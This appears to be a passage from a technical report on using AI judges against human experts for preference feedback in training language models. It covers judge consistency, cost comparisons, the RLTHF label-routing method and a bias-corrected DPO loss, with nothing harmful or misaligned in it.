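An AI judge applies the same instructions to every answer and doesn't get tired, but it isn't necessarily more consistent than a group of experts, because irrelevant details can change its verdict. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of each pair of summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times, and so a different summary, in 18% of cases. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56%.

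Human judgments vary too. PaLM 2 Large agreed with people's choices between summaries 78% of the time, while an earlier study had estimated that the annotators agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the annotators had been confident. Lawyers agreed less often in *JudgmentBench*, where a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, although the lawyers usually saw different versions of the texts.

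Averaging can reduce this variation when the judges are different people, since each lawyer brings different cases and training. It helps much less when one model answers repeatedly, because every answer draws on the same knowledge. When Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large write 16 separate explanations for each pair and averaged the resulting preferences, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

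AI judges have a clearer advantage in coverage. One model can grade questions about cardiology, tax and polymer chemistry. A human specialist can't, and Yang and colleagues let their lawyers skip tasks outside their field. But a model will also grade questions it can't judge reliably, usually without any sign that the grade is unreliable. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that the examples a judge finds hardest are often the most important ones for adapting a model to specialized work. If so, AI feedback is least reliable on many of the examples that training most needs to get right.

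Confidentiality can also limit coverage. Xu and colleagues point out that only an organization's own specialists may be allowed to see all of its data. An outside developer then can't check the judge's instructions against the difficult cases, and may not know which cases those are.

### What a million grades cost

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The AI figure covered two calls to GPT-4, one for each order of the answers, with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output per call. The human figure was an annotation service's price for reading about 304 words and did not include expert pay.

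*JudgmentBench* gives a better idea of what experts cost. Yang and colleagues value its 3,069 judgments at about $48,500, or about $16 each. This is an estimate, since many of the lawyers worked for free. It values time from two law firms at $1,000 an hour and time from lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour. The judgments took 242 hours in total, so the $48,500 estimate implies that only about 21 hours were valued at the higher rate. A judgment would cost about $10 if all the lawyers were paid $125 an hour, and about $79 if they were all paid $1,000.

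The costs for AI judges come from the actual bills for grading 6,400 medical answers in the 2026 experiments by Liu, Harrington and colleagues. The table scales all these figures to a training run with a million answers.

| Who grades | Cost per judgment | Cost of a million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.00015 | $155 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek together | $0.0007 | $700 |
| GPT-4o | $0.003 | $2,900 |
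| Lay annotators, 2023 estimate | $0.67 | $670,000 |
| Lawyers at $125 an hour | $10 | $9.9 million |
| Lawyers at the mixed rate in *JudgmentBench* | $16 | $16 million |

Grading legal memos could cost more than the table suggests, because the judges in it are not the newest or most expensive models and a legal memo takes longer to read than a medical answer. But even if each grade cost a hundred times as much as with the two judges together, the total would be $70,000, less than 1% of the cost of the lawyers. The lawyers would also need about 80,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work for one person.

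In practice, a developer would ask lawyers for perhaps 30,000 comparisons, not a million grades, and train a reward model to score the rest. The median comparison in *JudgmentBench* took 1.9 minutes, which costs $4 at $125 an hour, so 30,000 would cost about $120,000. This is the fairer figure to compare with the $700 for AI judges, although the developer might have to pay for more comparisons later, once the policy's answers no longer resembled the ones the lawyers saw.

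Checking AI feedback also takes expert time. If two lawyers each grade 300 answers with a rubric to test the judge before training, their time costs about $5,900 at the median of 4.7 minutes per answer. That is over eight times the cost of having the two AI judges grade the million answers. Expert time is likely to be the largest part of the feedback budget even when an AI model does nearly all the grading.

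### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Xu and colleagues try to find the labels that are most worth an expert's time. In their method, a language model first labels every preference pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The researchers then check how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Because most labels are right, the reward model mainly learns the correct pattern, and wrong labels tend to stand out as exceptions.

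Suppose the language model labeled the first answer as better in each of three pairs. The reward model scores the first answer 2.5 points higher in one pair, 0.1 points higher in the next, and 2.5 points lower in the last. The method keeps the first label, sends the second pair to a person, and reverses the third label automatically. It then trains a new reward model on the improved labels and repeats the process.

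On Reddit summaries and general dialogue, this matched the quality of full human labelling with only 6% to 7% of the human labels. Policies trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on fully human-labelled data. If the same saving were possible in law, the 30,000 comparisons would fall to about 2,000, and the cost from $120,000 to about $8,000.

If the language model consistently gives a wrong dose, the reward model will learn that error and agree strongly with the wrong labels, so no expert will see them. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the most confident labels, but fewer than 0.1% of the data. The automatic reversals could also do harm. A drug may be right for nearly everyone but dangerous in pregnancy, and a correct label for a pregnant patient might be reversed because it contradicts the usual pattern. In an expert field, it would be safer to have specialists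 review the reversals and a larger random sample of the confident labels.

Another approach uses a small number of human labels to estimate the AI labeller's bias and correct for it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this by adjusting the DPO loss. Some pairs have both an AI label and a human label, and the corrected loss is

$$L = L_{\text{AI}} - \left(L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{checked}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{checked}}\right)$$

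The first term is the ordinary loss on the AI-labelled pairs. The terms in brackets are the losses on the checked pairs, first with the AI labels and then with the human ones. Suppose these three losses are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60. The policy fits the AI labels better than the human ones, so the correction raises the loss to 0.58, and training now has a reason to close that gap. (The full method also weights the checked pairs in case their answers came from a different model.)

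In the main experiments, the researchers simulated a poor AI labeller by randomly reversing 40% of the human labels, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. Pooling the two kinds of label gave a policy whose summaries beat the reference summaries 65.0% of the time. The correction raised this to 78.8%, close to the 80.4% from using only human labels.

Randomly reversing labels is an odd way to test a method meant to remove systematic bias. A more realistic test used a small Qwen model to supply the AI labels and a much larger one in place of a human. The win rates were 72.3% with pooled labels, 79.1% with the correction and 83.7% with only the larger model's labels. The correction closed about 60% of the gap between pooled labels and the larger model's labels, compared with 90% in the simulation. The larger model also graded the results, and neither test involved an expert.

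There may be a limit to how many expert labels such corrections can save. *ABC-Align* (2026), another paper on combining AI labels with trusted ones, cites a proof about judges that are no more accurate than the model they judge. No unbiased correction can then reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels are available. A developer who would otherwise need 2,000 expert labels would still need at least 1,000. This limit is likely to matter most for the strongest policies, because a clearly better judge may not exist.

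### Three positions on who should judge

One position is that AI feedback is good enough once experts have supplied the facts. An expert writes a reference answer or approves a guideline, and an AI judge only has to check whether an answer agrees with it. In some tests, AI judges do this about as well as a second expert. Gunjal and colleagues also found that AI-written rubrics based on reference answers were as useful for training as rubrics written by physicians. Individual experts often disagree, so paying one to label each answer may produce a less reliable reward than using an AI judge and cost thousands of times as much.

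This argument is most convincing for questions with settled answers. Yang and colleagues note that the rubric result comes from fields where reference answers are unusually clean. Two good lawyers may disagree about the reference answer to a question of negotiating strategy, and an AI judge that follows one will treat the other's advice as a mistake.

Others hold that experts must keep judging answers directly where they disagree with each other or where mistakes could do serious harm. If half of a group of surgeons would operate and half would wait, their labels average 0.5, and the reward model learns to score the two choices about equally. An AI judge that always favours operating is consistent, but it hides the disagreement and trains the policy to favour operating too. A single surgeon's label would also hide the disagreement, so this argument supports asking several experts.

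If an expert check costs $16 and corrects the judge once in every 100 cases, it pays for itself when the average corrected mistake would have cost more than $1,600. A missed cancer costs far more than that, while a clumsy paragraph costs far less. This argument for using experts lacks direct evidence. Existing experiments show that AI judges make expert-level mistakes, but not that a policy trained on experts' judgments would make fewer dangerous mistakes.

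The third position is that a mixture of human and AI feedback is best, because people and models make different mistakes and their feedback costs very different amounts. This position has the most experimental support, but nearly all of it comes from everyday tasks, simulated labels or, in the tutoring study, a reward model that nobody used for training. Google trained AMIE on both human and AI preferences for medical conversations, but its trial couldn't separate their effects.

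How developers combine human and AI labels seems to matter more than whether they combine them. When Lee and colleagues pooled the two kinds of labels for summaries, the policy did no better than with human labels alone. Combining all the tutoring data didn't help either, and pooling was the weakest option Xia and colleagues tested. The gains came from choosing which AI-generated pairs to add, choosing which labels people should check, or correcting for the difference between human and AI labels.
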